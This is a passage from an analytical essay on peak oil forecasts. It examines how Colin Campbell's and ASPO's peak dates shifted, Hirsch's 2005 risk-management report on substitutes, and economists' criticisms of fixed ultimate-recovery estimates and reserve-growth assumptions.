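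So the explanation works only if the understated reserves outweighed the overstated ones, and some evidence suggests they did. The world had produced roughly 800 Gb by 1998, so a midpoint in that year implies an ultimate recovery of about 1,600 Gb, compared with 1,800 Gb in the 1995 study. Under the midpoint rule, the extra 200 Gb delays the midpoint by about four years, to 2002. Better data can explain that change, but not the whole ten-year move from 1995 to 2005. Part of the rest may come from comparing different events, such as the start of a plateau in one forecast and its middle in the other.

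### Several dates from one model

Campbell then kept the estimate of 1,800 Gb for several years. In *Better Understanding Urged For Rapidly Depleting Reserves* (1997), he divided it into 784 Gb produced by the end of 1996, 836 Gb in reserves and 180 Gb yet to be found. In *Depletion patterns show change due for production of conventional oil* (1997), he described a crisis in two stages. Prices would rise before 2000, once the five main Gulf producers supplied 30% of world demand. World output would stay on a plateau for about ten years, until their share reached 50%, and then fall by about 3.3% a year. The *Scientific American* article would later treat the price rise and plateau as only one possibility. Oil & Gas Journal's *Three world oil forecasts predict peak oil production* (2003) summarises the version in Campbell's book of the same year, which has a plateau of 67 Mb/d from 1998 to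 2008.

A forecast with a ten-year plateau has no obvious peak year, and commentators picked different ones:

- In September 1998, Knott (1998), in *Oil orthodoxies*, reported that Campbell expected the midpoint around 2001.
- In the same month, The Christian Science Monitor gave his peak as 2010.
- The Oil & Gas Journal article lists 2003, which is the middle of the plateau.
- Bentley and Smith, in *World Oil Production Peak*, list the 1995 study under 2005.
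- Ugo Bardi of the University of Florence, in *Peak oil, 20 years later* (2019), reads the *Scientific American* article as a forecast for 2004 or 2005.

These dates differ by up to nine years, although they all come from the same estimate of 1,800 Gb and much the same model. Comparing the 2001 date with the 2010 one would wrongly suggest that Campbell had postponed his forecast.

Campbell did raise his estimate of ultimate recovery in 1999. Bentley and Smith list a forecast from that year with a peak around 2010 and an ultimate recovery of 2,000 Gb, which is 200 Gb higher than before. They give no reason for the increase. An extra 200 Gb delays the midpoint by about four years, so some of the apparent five-year move from 2005 to 2010 probably comes from giving the end of the plateau as the peak date.

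Knott reports that Campbell also expected a price shock around 2000 and a chronic physical shortage about ten years later. When he made the forecast, oil was selling for around $13 a barrel. In *Peak Oil*, an essay he seems to have written in about 2001, Campbell (2005) blamed the low price on mild weather, recession in Asia, the collapse of the rouble and an overestimate of supply by the International Energy Agency (IEA). He attributed the 300% rise that followed to depletion and called the fall at the end of 2000 "anomalous". Prices cannot count against the forecast if every rise is taken as evidence of depletion and every fall is put down to a special cause.

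### Changed categories

Campbell's 1997 peak date applied only to conventional oil, although he also published a tentative forecast for all hydrocarbons. He expected other kinds of oil to soften the decline but to have "virtually no impact on peak". After ASPO was founded, he and the Uppsala group developed the model further and showed the other kinds of oil separately. According to Bentley and Smith, conventional oil in ASPO's March 2003 version stays close to its maximum until around 2010 and then declines. Deepwater and polar oil together also peak at about that time, and heavy oil and tar sands grow too slowly to make up the difference.

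By 2007 the newsletter was giving a date for all categories together. UKERC describes the late-2008 model as having 1,900 Gb of regular conventional oil and a total of 2,425 Gb for all categories up to 2100, so the other categories added 525 Gb. The estimate for regular oil was 100 Gb higher than the 1997 figure for conventional oil, even though Campbell's definition was at least as narrow. In 2009 Campbell put the peak of regular oil in 2005 and the peak of all categories in 2008, so by his reckoning the other categories had delayed the peak by three years.

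The change of category matters most for the 2005 date. In the September 2004 profile, Campbell and his allies say that the world could pass the peak as early as the following year, and that global production will then fall, "never to rise again". The profile does not limit this forecast to regular oil, though Campbell may have made the distinction and the journalist left it out. Five years later, Campbell applied the 2005 date only to regular oil.

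Campbell accepted part of this criticism. In *Looking back 10 years* (2008), he wrote that the *Scientific American* article had not emphasised the problem of definition, and that there was no agreed boundary between conventional and other oil. Hall and Ramírez-Pascualli, who admired the article, went further in 2013. They thought that "conventional oil" had lost its earlier meaning as technology changed, and that updating the old estimates would be meaningless and perhaps misleading.

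### Changed assumptions about demand and the Gulf

ASPO moved its peak date for all categories of oil three times in about a year. Its newsletter gave 2011 in July 2007 and 2010 in January 2008. In May 2008 ASPO's Irish branch, which Campbell ran, revised its model and moved the peak to 2007. By the end of the year the forecast was a peak of 81.0 Mb/d in 2008.

A small change in the assumed path of production could have caused the move in May, while new information about the size of the resource is unlikely to have done so. The model's curve was nearly flat at the top. If output is 81.0 Mb/d in 2007 and 81.2 in 2010, the peak is in 2010, but lowering the second figure by 0.3 Mb/d, less than half a percent, moves the peak to 2007. Under the midpoint rule, with the world then producing roughly 30 Gb a year, bringing the peak forward three years by revising the resource would mean removing about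 180 Gb from ultimate recovery. That is more than all the oil Campbell expected explorers still to find.

One of the changed assumptions was the path of Gulf output. In the 1997 model, the five Gulf producers raised their output to fill the gap between demand and everyone else's supply. In the 2008 model, according to UKERC, Campbell preferred to assume that their output would stay roughly flat until they were using up about 3% of their remaining oil each year. Flat Gulf output does not offset declines elsewhere, so world production peaks sooner. It is not clear that this was the revision ASPO made in May 2008, but it would have moved the peak in the same direction.

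Campbell also stopped modelling demand specifically. In April 1997 he had assumed that it would grow by 2% a year until the Gulf producers raised prices. In 2008 he instead assumed that production would grow at a modest rate in countries that had not reached their midpoints. This made the 2008 date hard to interpret, because a recession began to cut oil consumption in the same year. Campbell recognised this in 2009, and argued that the oil price had triggered the recession.

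### Dates for single countries

Campbell built his world forecast from forecasts for individual countries, some of which were accurate. Resilience's *Reflection on Colin Campbell's 1999 predictions* (2004) compares the peak dates he gave in 1999 with production up to 2003. It lists eight countries as successes, including the United Kingdom (predicted and actual peak in 1999), Norway (predicted 2000, actual 2001) and Oman (2001 for both). By 2003, British output had fallen 22% from its peak.

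The list slightly overstates Campbell's success. Egypt, Gabon and Argentina had their highest output between 1996 and 1998, so by 1999 he was predicting only that they would not recover. Congo is counted as a success although its output peaked three years before his date. Still, his forecasts for Britain and for Norway, a major exporter, were good.

Some of Campbell's dates for other large producers were too early. In December 1997 he expected Mexico to peak in a year or two and China around 2000. Aleklett's group later dated Mexico's peak to 2004. In 2007 a German forecasting group whose work UKERC reviews still listed China as not yet having peaked.

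### The Uppsala group's forecasts

Aleklett's group at Uppsala also made forecasts that did not rely on Campbell's model. In a 2007 thesis, Fredrik Robelius modelled some 330 giant fields individually, assuming that output from a field in decline would fall by 6%, 10% or 16% a year, and added other sources such as deepwater projects and tar sands. According to UKERC, world output peaked in 2008 in his worst case and in 2013 in his best. In the best case, production could rise faster than demand, which he assumed would grow by 1.4% a year. If producers pumped only enough to meet demand, the oil they saved would delay the peak to 2018. Robelius gave a range of 2008 to 2018, which the group was revising downwards by the time of the UKERC review.

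The group went further in November 2009, when *The Peak of the Oil Age* (Aleklett, Höök and colleagues, 2009) concluded that world production had "very probably passed its maximum". The paper projected a total supply of 75 Mb/d in 2030, 26 Mb/d below the IEA's forecast. Most of the difference was in crude oil, which it projected at about 55 Mb/d, compared with the IEA's 75.

They accepted the IEA's estimate that output from fields already in production would shrink from about 71 Mb/d in 2007 to 27 Mb/d in 2030. The dispute was over how fast companies could drain new fields. Aleklett and colleagues measured this with the depletion rate,

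$$\delta = \frac{q}{U-Q}$$

where *q* is a year's production, *U* is ultimate recovery and *Q* is the oil produced so far. In the regions they studied, the rate had stayed below 7%. The United Kingdom came closest, with 6.9% at its peak, while the United States had reached only 2.6%. The IEA expected fields that companies had found but not yet developed to yield 22.5 Mb/d in 2030, or 8.2 Gb in the year. On its figures about 80 Gb would be left in those fields at the start of 2030, which gives a depletion rate of about 10%.

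This objection is reasonable, because the IEA was assuming a rate that no region had reached before. But Aleklett and colleagues also said that 7% was only the highest rate seen so far, and that nobody could say what very high prices might make possible. Their limit also applies to a given stock of oil, so it does not rule out a large new source missing from the IEA's list.

The projection was much less severe than Campbell's. UKERC calculates that output in his 2008 model fell by about 2.1% a year after the peak. At that rate, output would fall from 81 Mb/d to about 51 Mb/d in 2030. The two most prominent people in ASPO agreed that the peak had probably passed, but their projections for 2030 differed by 24 Mb/d.

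### How certain Campbell was, and what he expected to follow

Campbell was much more confident about how much oil there was than about the year of the peak. In 1997 he asked whether his numbers were wrong and answered, "Yes, of course they are", but "not that wrong". His aim was "to identify the climate, not the weather". In the same article, though, he called it almost inconceivable that explorers had missed any large oil province.

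He did not express either kind of confidence as a number, and none of the dates in the table came with a probability. This is odd, since Campbell wanted the industry to attach probabilities to its reserves, and in April 1997 he compared the problem to estimating the chance that a hurricane will hit a particular place. Official forecasters gave wide ranges, such as the IEA's "between 2013 and 2037", which Taipei Times (2005) contrasted with Campbell's analysis. A range that wide has limited use for planning, but it shows which years would prove the forecaster wrong. From "not that wrong", a reader could not tell whether a peak in 2015 or 2030 would still count as a success.

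Campbell's predictions of the consequences were specific and became more severe. In April 1997 he wrote that the world's stability was "in serious jeopardy", but in December he denied that this was a doomsday message, because a more sustainable world might be a better place to live. By 2004, according to Resilience, he was so sure of a financial crash that he had moved much of his savings into Norwegian bonds. *Former BP Geologist Confirms 2005 Global Oil Peak* (Ahmed, 2010) reports that in May 2005 he predicted a falling stock market and a banking crisis between 2008 and 2012. Ahmed, whose institute published Campbell's 2010 report, wrote this after the crisis had happened. In 2009 Campbell warned that by 2050 there would be enough oil for fewer than half of the 6.7 billion people then alive to keep their way of life. This follows from his model, in which a decline of 2.1% a year from 2008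 leaves about 41% of the supply by 2050.

In 2004, according to Resilience, Campbell considered the exact year of the peak less important than the fact that it was coming. In 2009 he wrote that the debate about the date missed the point, which was the long decline afterwards. But the date also matters, because a government that expects output to fall from 2008 has to act very differently from one that expects it to fall from 2040.

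Campbell repeated the argument in December 2018, aged 87, in a letter that Bardi published in *Peak Oil 20 Years Later* (2018). He still thought that regular conventional oil had peaked in 2005. He blamed the difficulty of forecasting on the lack of clear definitions for the different kinds of oil and on the way people reported reserves: explorers exaggerated to get their wells approved, engineers started low because they earned praise when the figures rose, and OPEC governments competed for quotas. He expected a recession comparable to that of the 1930s. In 2009 he had dated the peak of all categories of oil to 2008. He now considered it uncertain but "imminent", and gave neither a year nor a new estimate of ultimate recovery.

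## Hirsch's 2005 report: peak oil as a risk to prepare for

In *Peaking of World Oil Production* (2005), Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling asked how long it would take to prepare for a peak in oil production, whereas Campbell wanted to know when the peak would come. The US Department of Energy paid for the study, which carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the government's. They listed twelve forecasts by other people, ranging from 2006 to no visible peak, and did not calculate a date of their own. They thought nobody could know which forecast was right. They counted any peak within 20 years as "soon", because preparation might take that long.

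However, Hirsch and colleagues did favor the earlier of two peak dates that the department's statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), had calculated. Both calculations assumed an ultimate recovery of 3,003 Gb and 2% annual growth before the peak. Output would peak in 2016 if it then fell by 2% a year, and in 2037 if it fell much faster, because a steeper decline leaves more of the oil to be produced before the peak. They found 2016 "much more credible" because output in the Lower 48 (the United States without Alaska and Hawaii) had risen and fallen at similar rates. They also wrote that even the most optimistic forecasts put the peak less than 25 years away, although one forecaster on their own list expected no visible peak.

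### How quickly substitutes could arrive

Hirsch and colleagues considered only options that could eventually supply or save millions of barrels of liquid fuel a day with technology that was already commercial or nearly so. For a new fuel, at least one plant had to have made more than 10,000 barrels a day for two years, at under $50 a barrel. Five options passed, and they modeled each as contributing nothing during a delay and then growing in a straight line, which looks like a wedge on a graph.

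| Option | Main assumption | Delay (years) | Contribution after ten more years (Mb/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil and tar sands | Venezuela and Canada fit about 25 years of expected growth into ten | 3 | 8 |
| Liquid fuel from coal | Five plants of 100,000 barrels a day open every year | 4 | 5 |
| Efficient vehicles | US fuel economy standards rise by 50% in two steps, and other countries together save as much as the US | 3 | 3 |
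| Enhanced oil recovery | Carbon dioxide pumped into old fields raises world output by 3% | 5 | 3 |
| Liquid fuel from natural gas | Output reaches 1 Mb/d within five years | 3 | 2 |

These figures assume a crash programme, in which governments and companies everywhere decide overnight to go ahead. Hirsch and colleagues called this optimistic. They based the coal estimate partly on the South African company Sasol, which built a plant in just over three years after the Iranian revolution of 1978–79. Sasol was copying an existing plant on the same site, so Hirsch and colleagues allowed more time for the rest of the world. In the heavy-oil estimate, they ignored Venezuela's politics, which they considered extremely unstable.

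The published total does not quite match the individual estimates. Hirsch and colleagues expected the five options together to provide 15 to 20 Mb/d ten years after the decision to start. By then heavy oil would have been growing for only seven years and would supply 5.6 Mb/d. Calculating the other options the same way brings the total to 13.6 Mb/d.

### Three starting dates

They then compared these contributions with an imaginary peak of 100 Mb/d. World production was about 82 Mb/d at the time, and they chose the round number only as an illustration. After the peak, output falls by 2% a year, roughly as it had in the Lower 48, while demand continues to grow by 2%. After *t* years the gap between them, in Mb/d, is

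$$G(t) = 100\,(1.02^{t} - 0.98^{t})$$

The table shows the shortfall left after subtracting the contributions of the five options, for a crash programme that begins at the peak, or ten or twenty years before it.

| Years after the peak | Gap before substitutes (Mb/d) | Shortfall, start at the peak | Shortfall, start 10 years before | Shortfall, start 20 years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
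| 10 | 40 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 | 61 | 37 | 16 | 0 |
| 20 | 82 | 47 | 26 | 5 |

Hirsch and colleagues presented their results as graphs and reached similar conclusions. If the world waited until the peak to start, it would be short of fuel for more than two decades. Starting ten years before the peak would delay the shortage until about a decade after it, and starting twenty years before might prevent the shortage. The 5 Mb/d in the last column is consistent with this, because the programme would already have replaced about 100 Gb of oil by the peak, and some of that oil would still be in the ground.

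More than half of the gap comes from growing demand, which accounts for 22 of the 40 Mb/d after ten years. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledged that higher prices were sure to reduce demand, but left this out as too complicated. World output of liquid fuels grew by about 1% a year from 2005 to 2014, according to EIA data in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)* (2016). If demand grows at that rate, the shortfall from a late start is 15 Mb/d instead of 27 after ten years, and 21 instead of 47 after twenty. If demand stays flat, the shortfall never exceeds 7 Mb/d and disappears after about 18 years.

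Hirsch and colleagues answered this by arguing that when high prices cut demand, people lose jobs and income, so the cut "is the problem, not the solution". That is true of some cuts, but people can also use less oil without becoming poorer. By their own figures, the share of US oil that power stations burned fell from 10% to 3% between 1973 and 2003, while the economy grew by 140%.

### The argument for starting early

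Hirsch and colleagues treated the peak as a problem of risk management:

1. Nobody knows when the peak will come.
2. Preparing for it takes more than a decade.
3. Starting too late would do far more harm than starting too early.
4. Governments should therefore start well before the peak. Since it may be close, that means starting now.

Hirsch (2005), in *The Inevitable Peaking of World Oil Production*, called the date of the peak "almost irrelevant" because preparation would take so long. That would be right if the peak were certain to come within about twenty years. If it were forty years away, governments could wait two decades and still have time. The date was uncertain, but that does not by itself justify starting preparations immediately. Hirsch also needed at least a rough probability that the peak was near, and he did not give one.

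Hirsch also thought waiting for a warning was dangerous. In *Shaping the peak of world oil production*, he examined Texas, North America, the United Kingdom and Norway, and found that the peak was not obvious a year in advance in any of them. He described all four as certainly or almost certainly past their peaks. But Texas and North America have since produced more than ever before, so the peaks in half of his main examples were not final. The other two are small compared with the world, where rises and falls in different countries partly cancel out.

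### How slow preparation is

There is better evidence that preparation is slow. Half of American cars lasted more than 17 years, and Hirsch and colleagues estimated that replacing half the country's cars at the normal rate would take 10 to 15 years and cost $1.3 trillion. Fuel economy standards also took years to have much effect. Congress passed them in 1975, after the 1973 oil crisis, and they applied from 1978, but the average car on the road did not become much more efficient until the mid-1980s or later.

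Tight oil provides a separate test because it was not one of the five options. Hirsch and colleagues rejected "shale oil" as not ready, but they meant a different product, made by heating rock that contains solid organic matter. They mentioned horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing only as ways to get more out of existing reservoirs. By Deming's figures, US output rose by about 7.4 Mb/d between 2008 and 2019, mostly because of tight oil. That is close to the 8 Mb/d that Hirsch and colleagues expected from heavy oil, their largest option, in ten years of growth under a crash programme.

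Hirsch and his co-authors were about right that adding several million barrels a day takes a decade. But tight oil companies did it without a crash programme, and they did not need ten or twenty years' notice of a peak. According to Econbrowser's *The peak in world oil production is yet to come*, without tight oil and tar sands, world crude production would have been lower in 2012 than in 2005.

Hirsch and colleagues refused to add a wedge for unknown technologies because it would be "purely speculative". In their defence, few people in 2005 expected the tight oil boom, and a careful planner should not rely on a technology that may never arrive. But leaving out the wedge amounts to assuming that such technologies will contribute nothing for decades, which is also speculative and makes the shortfall look larger.

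### What starting too early would cost

Hirsch and colleagues wrote that a crash programme that proved unnecessary would be costly and could waste resources, but they did not estimate the cost. They listed a comparison of early and late action as a topic for further study. Eight months later Hirsch described the cost as "a relatively modest misallocation of resources", again without giving a figure. In Resilience's *Exclusive interview* (2010), he said the department ended its support for work on peak oil after a follow-up study in 2006.

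The comparison is easy to set up. Let *p* be the probability that the peak comes within twenty years, *L* the loss that a crash programme would then prevent, and *C* the money it would waste if no peak came. The programme is worth starting if

$$pL > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

In its first twenty years the programme would produce about 88 Gb of extra oil and substitute fuel. If each barrel cost $10 more than ordinary oil and no peak came in that time, about $0.9 trillion would be wasted. Hirsch and colleagues thought the approach of the peak could cost the United States about $4 trillion, as much as all its oil disruptions since the early 1970s. The programme is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a peak within twenty years is above 18%, or above about 40% if each barrel cost $30 more. Counting losses in other countries would lower these thresholds.

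Many people in 2005 would have put the chance above 18%, so the argument from risk is fairly reasonable. But it is weaker than it looks, because the programme would prevent a smaller loss if high prices reduced demand and brought in new supply anyway. The estimate of waste also leaves out the carbon dioxide from dozens of coal plants.

Such waste had happened before, when American companies worked intensively on oil shale in the late 1970s and early 1980s, then abandoned all their large projects after the oil price fell in the mid-1980s. Hirsch and colleagues recognised that OPEC could undercut a new programme in the same way if the peak was still far off. This risk was a good reason to consider smaller steps, such as tightening vehicle standards and designing fuel plants without building them yet. But they assumed a full crash programme in all three of their cases, so they did not test whether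 cheaper preparation would have given most of the benefit.

### Hirsch's own date

Hirsch later predicted when production would peak. In Resilience's *Interview with Bob Hirsch* (2009), he said that the world no longer had the 10 or 20 years that two of the cases required, which implied a peak before 2019. In *Interview with Bob Hirsch on his team’s new book* (2010), Andrews noted that Hirsch had previously resisted giving a time frame. Hirsch replied that world production of all liquid fuels would probably start to decline "in the next two to five years", between late 2012 and late 2015.

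He had changed his mind because production had been on a plateau since the middle of 2004, staying within a band of 4% or 5%. In the Resilience interview he said he did not think it could go any higher. He added in December 2010, on the blog for his new book, The Impending World Energy Mess (2011), that production outside OPEC had hardly responded to prices above $50 a barrel, which he took as a strong sign that it was near its maximum.

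But a few years of high prices were too short a test. In 2005 Hirsch and colleagues attributed small rises in Lower 48 output in the mid-1980s and early 1990s to the price jumps of 1973 and 1979, about a decade earlier, explaining that large investments in oil fields take time to produce results. By the same reasoning, much of the response to the high prices of the 2000s would come after 2010.

The plateau was also a problem for Hirsch's earlier work, which had warned of a sharp peak. He admitted to Andrews that he had expected such a peak, and said he could not think of anyone who had predicted the plateau. But in 1997 Campbell had predicted a plateau, although one that started earlier and included only conventional oil.

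Hirsch expected the decline to be disastrous. In slides from October 2010, he compared a crash programme with a production decline of 4% a year (Hirsch 2010). He assumed that world GDP would fall by the same percentage as the oil supply, as he believed US GDP had in 1973 and 1979. With the 2005 estimates for the five options, both the supply and GDP would be about 18% lower after ten years. In the Resilience interview he said that GDP could easily fall by 20% or 30%. The assumption about GDP relies heavily on two sudden and fairly short shocks. People have much more time to replace cars and switch fuels over a decade.

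A year later, in Resilience's *Weak world GDP growth & "peak oil"* (2011), Hirsch and his colleagues kept to the same deadline, expecting the decline in "the next 1-4 years". They thought the weak world economy would delay it only negligibly. The forecast was wrong. According to Fabius Maximus, world output of liquid fuels rose from 88.1 Mb/d in 2010 to 93.2 in 2014 and 97.9 in the third quarter of 2015. Output in 2010 was already 3.5% above its 2005 level, so it was starting to leave the plateau in the year Hirsch made the forecast.

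### The natural gas forecast and the untested cases

In the 2005 study, Hirsch and colleagues also wrote that North American natural gas production was "now almost certainly in decline" and that experts had been far too optimistic about it. They asked why anyone should trust the optimists about oil if the experts had been so wrong about gas. US gas production began to rise the following year and passed its 1973 record in 2011, because companies had learned to extract gas from shale. The EIA's forecast of 27.1 trillion cubic feet for 2020, which Hirsch and colleagues had criticised as too optimistic, turned out to be too low. They were right that gas would be a useful guide to oil, but it supported the optimists, since the same drilling methods soon produced tight oil.

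The three cases cannot be scored in this way because they describe what would happen if world output peaked and then fell by 2% a year, and governments responded with a crash programme at one of three dates. Output did not decline in that way, and no government started such a programme, so the growth in production does not show that a late start would have been harmless. Hirsch told Andrews in 2010 that the study's findings had "held up remarkably well" and that nobody had strongly argued that its estimates for the five options were wrong. But nobody had tried to build fuel plants at that speed, so the estimates had not really been tested.

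## The critics' case against the method

Hirsch's argument for urgent preparation assumed that the peak was close, and forecasts of a close peak relied on low estimates of ultimate recovery. Several economists and engineers expected these estimates to keep proving too low. The economist Morris Adelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made this argument with Michael Lynch, then also at MIT. Henry Linden of the Illinois Institute of Technology and the consultants at Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA) made similar arguments. They published the main criticisms below between 1997 and 2006, before the outcome was known.

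### Ultimate recovery as an economic quantity

Adelman and Lynch (1997), in *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism*, objected to the idea of a fixed ultimate recovery. They compared proved reserves to a shop's inventory, which companies pay to restock as they sell it. Countries outside OPEC had 29 Gb of proved reserves in 1944. By the end of 1995 they had produced 433 Gb and still had 231 Gb in proved reserves. To know where this process would end, a forecaster would have to predict future science and technology, which Adelman and Lynch thought impossible.

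Even in a single field, they wrote, reserves depend on the peak output, the decline rate and the point at which production no longer pays. If output starts at *q*₀, declines by a constant proportion *d* each year and stops at *q*ₘ, the field yields

$$N = \frac{q_0-q_m}{d}$$

Suppose a field produces 10 million barrels a year, declines at 10% a year and closes when output falls to 2 million. Its reserves are 80 million barrels. If a higher price keeps the field open until output falls to 1 million, its reserves rise to 90 million. If the owner instead drills extra wells that slow the decline to 8%, its reserves rise to 100 million, although nobody has found a new field.

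Adelman and Lynch also noted that the inflation-adjusted oil price had fallen by about 75% in roughly fifteen years. They argued that this should have cut output sharply if depletion was raising costs, but output grew. The price comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it starts from the very high prices around 1980, which politics and OPEC had done much to raise. Their more direct evidence is a 1989 survey, co-written by Adelman, which found that the cost of developing oil outside the United States kept falling from 1955 to 1985.

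Campbell replied to this kind of argument in *Industry urged to watch for regular oil production peaks, depletion signals*, published in Oil & Gas Journal in July 2003. He argued that miners can work thinner coal seams when prices rise, but that ordinary oil is "either there in profitable abundance, or it is not there at all" because the boundary between oil and water in a reservoir is abrupt. He thought technology kept production high for longer without adding much to reserves, and he called economists who disagreed "Flat-Earth". Campbell was right about the boundary, but companies leave much of the oil in a reservoir behind. His own article puts average recovery at about 40%, so more than half the oil in known fields remained, and better techniques or higher prices could make more of it recoverable.

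The economists' position has a different problem: it is hard to disprove. If new knowledge can always create reserves, no estimate of the total amount of oil can count against it. Adelman and Lynch partly avoided this by naming two signs of growing scarcity, rising development costs and a rising price for oil still in the ground. They saw neither, but they admitted that although knowledge had outpaced depletion so far, "No law says this must continue forever."

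They did not foresee where the extra oil would come from. Shale oil, they wrote, had been promising a century earlier and had "gone nowhere". They probably meant oil made by heating rock, but they did not anticipate tight oil in their article either. They predicted only that more oil would come from some source, a year before "The End of Cheap Oil" appeared.

### Estimates that proved too low

If forecasters treat a growing quantity as fixed, their estimates should mostly be too low. Adelman and Lynch gave several examples. In 1986 Petroconsultants, whose data Campbell later used, warned that an "unstoppable" decline in oil output outside OPEC would begin well before 1990. Ten years later, non-OPEC output was 15% higher. In 1978 Richard Nehring of the RAND Corporation estimated how much oil fields would ultimately produce, allowing for growth. By 1996, past production plus proved reserves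 exceeded his most optimistic figure in 22 of 39 cases.

Linden (1998), in *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price*, made the same comparison for Campbell. In 1996 Campbell's preferred estimate of the world's ultimate recovery was 1,750 Gb. By the end of 1997 the world had produced about 810 Gb and reported 1,020 Gb of proved reserves, a total of 1,830 Gb before counting future discoveries. But Linden acknowledged that Campbell did not accept the reported reserves and put the median figure at 836 Gb. That lowers the total to about 1,650 Gb and removes the contradiction, so the comparison would persuade only readers who already trusted OPEC's reserve figures.

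Hubbert's last estimate of total recoverable oil in the Lower 48, from 1980, was about 163 Gb, while Linden put past production plus proved reserves there at 184 Gb by 1997. CERA, which expected no world peak before 2030, made a similar point in 2006. According to Hart Energy, CERA's analyst Peter Jackson calculated that Lower 48 output in 2005 was 66% higher than Hubbert had projected. CERA blamed this on a model that "fails to recognize that recoverable-reserve estimates evolve with time".

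Lynch made the most detailed case in *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003), published in the same issue as Campbell's article. He mostly compared Campbell's estimates with later ones. Campbell's figure for the world's ultimate recovery rose from 1,575 Gb in 1989 to 1,950 Gb in 2002. The increase of 375 Gb exceeded the roughly 300 Gb the world produced in those years, and Lynch took this as a sign that oil resources were growing faster than people used them.

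Even with the higher estimates, Campbell's method put the peak about five years closer than before. Under the midpoint rule only half of the increase counts, so the extra oil delays the peak by about eight years, and thirteen years had passed. The rising estimates show that his early dates were wrong, but they are compatible with a later peak.

Lynch also found that in 30 of 57 countries, the oil already discovered exceeded Campbell and Laherrère's 1997 estimate of ultimate recovery. Unbiased estimates should prove too low for about half of countries, but only once production has ended. More than half of these were too low within about five years, and further discoveries could only add to the number. However, the count treats small and large producers alike, and Lynch does not say whose reserve figures he used. If they were official figures, Campbell would have disputed some of them.

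### What British output showed

The British government published production data for every field, so anyone could check claims about the North Sea. According to Lynch, Campbell forecast in 1991 that British output would fall by 10% a year, which would have left it at 43% of its starting level after eight years. Instead, output stayed flat until 1999. Lynch attributed the error to Campbell's belief that neither growth in old fields nor new small and medium-sized fields would add much.

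Campbell's next forecast, in 1997, was better. He predicted that European production would peak in 1999 and then fall by 7% a year. Lynch, who was right about the 1991 forecast, dismissed this one too, because he calculated that British output had fallen by less than 2% a year since 1999. He seems to have been wrong about that decline. The comparison of Campbell's country forecasts published by Resilience shows that British output had fallen by 22% by 2003, or about 6% a year.

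Lynch also tested the straight-line check that Campbell and Laherrère used to estimate the size of declining fields. Of the 21 British fields whose output had peaked at more than 2 million tonnes a year (about 40,000 barrels a day), only seven declined along a clear straight line. The others gave no clear end point or pointed to a false one. In the Murchison field, for example, output fell and then levelled off. Lynch complained that Laherrère published only a few examples from each country, and that the East Texas field, which did not seem to fit, was missing from Laherrère's later work.

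Campbell and Laherrère never said the check would work for every field. It had worked very well for Thistle, and it could still expose an implausible reserve figure if used selectively. But Campbell had written that "the immutable physics of the reservoirs" determines depletion. If physics alone explained it, the method should have worked in far more than a third of large British fields. New investment can change the slope of the line, and the graph cannot show in advance whether an owner will invest.

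### False ceilings in creaming curves

Lynch argued that the ceiling, or asymptote, that forecasters read off a creaming curve could be an illusion, partly because of the order in which the fields were plotted. If explorers find fields of 1, 5, 2, 8 and 4 units, in that order, the running total is 1, 6, 8, 16 and 20, with no sign of a limit. If an analyst ranks the same fields from largest to smallest, the total goes 8, 13, 17, 19 and 20, and seems to be levelling off just above 20. Lynch thought Laherrère had drawn some of his curves this way. When Lynch plotted British fields by date of discovery, the ceiling was much less clear.

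This objection does not apply to a properly drawn curve. Campbell described the method in 2003 as plotting discoveries against exploratory wells or dates, which keeps them in the order they were made. Lynch's other objection is harder to answer. He drew curves for British fields using the reserve estimates made in different years. Each curve had an obvious ceiling, but the later ones were higher because the estimated sizes of the fields had grown. An analyst in any of those years would have seen a convincing limit that was too low.

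The curve can also flatten because people stop drilling in the best places. Laherrère calculated that the first 1,920 exploratory wells in the Middle East had found 723 Gb by 1980, while the next 1,760 found only 32 Gb by 2000. The average found per well fell from about 380 million barrels to 18 million, and he concluded that the region had little left to find. Lynch replied that the later wells were in different countries. The number of drilling rigs in Iran and Iraq fell from about 80 in the late 1970s to about 20 after their war began, while drilling increased in Oman, Syria and Yemen, which have much less oil. Governments that already had decades of reserves also had little reason to look for more.

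Lynch's explanation is plausible, but he had no country-by-country data on exploratory wells and relied on rig counts instead. To support it, he cited two then-recent discoveries, Kashagan in Kazakhstan and Azadegan in Iran, which he said reportedly held more than 10% of the oil that Campbell and Laherrère expected the world still to discover.

Campbell accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that a region could go through several cycles of discovery, for example when companies moved offshore, and that the method worked best within a single geological province. Laherrère still called the creaming curve "the most efficient way to assess the potential of oil" in *Deffeyes comments*.

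Later tests support the critics more. Sorrell and Speirs applied various curve-fitting methods to data from several regions and got inconsistent results that depended on the type of curve, the number of curves and the years included. They thought the methods' faults were more likely to make estimates too low than too high. They wanted much wider margins of error but did not recommend giving up curve fitting.

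### The dispute over reserve growth

Reserve growth was the largest quantity in dispute. In 2000 the US Geological Survey (USGS) included it in a world assessment for the first time, and estimated that known fields outside the United States would grow by 612 Gb between 1995 and 2025. Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs (2009) explain in *The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth* that the USGS measured how American fields had grown as they aged and assumed that some 13,600 oil and gas fields elsewhere would do the same. The USGS called the estimate preliminary, and Thompson and colleagues put its standard deviation at 250 Gb.

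Laherrère and Bentley thought the comparison was invalid. The American pattern came from proved reserves, which grow as companies correct cautious figures, while for most other countries the USGS used P50 estimates. This was a good objection, but it was not decisive, because P50 estimates did not stay steady.

In Petroconsultants' database, reserve estimates for 186 giant fields outside the United States rose by 26% between 1981 and 1996, more than the pattern of growth in American fields would have suggested. In Britain, estimates for the largest fields rose by about 50% on average over 27 years, and none fell. Estimates for smaller fields rose by only 20%, although they fell for many of those discovered after 1980. Lynch reports that staff at IHS Energy, which later owned the database, expected 373 Gb of reserve growth and put the world's remaining oil at more than 2,200 Gb, compared with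 Campbell and Laherrère's 1,100 Gb.

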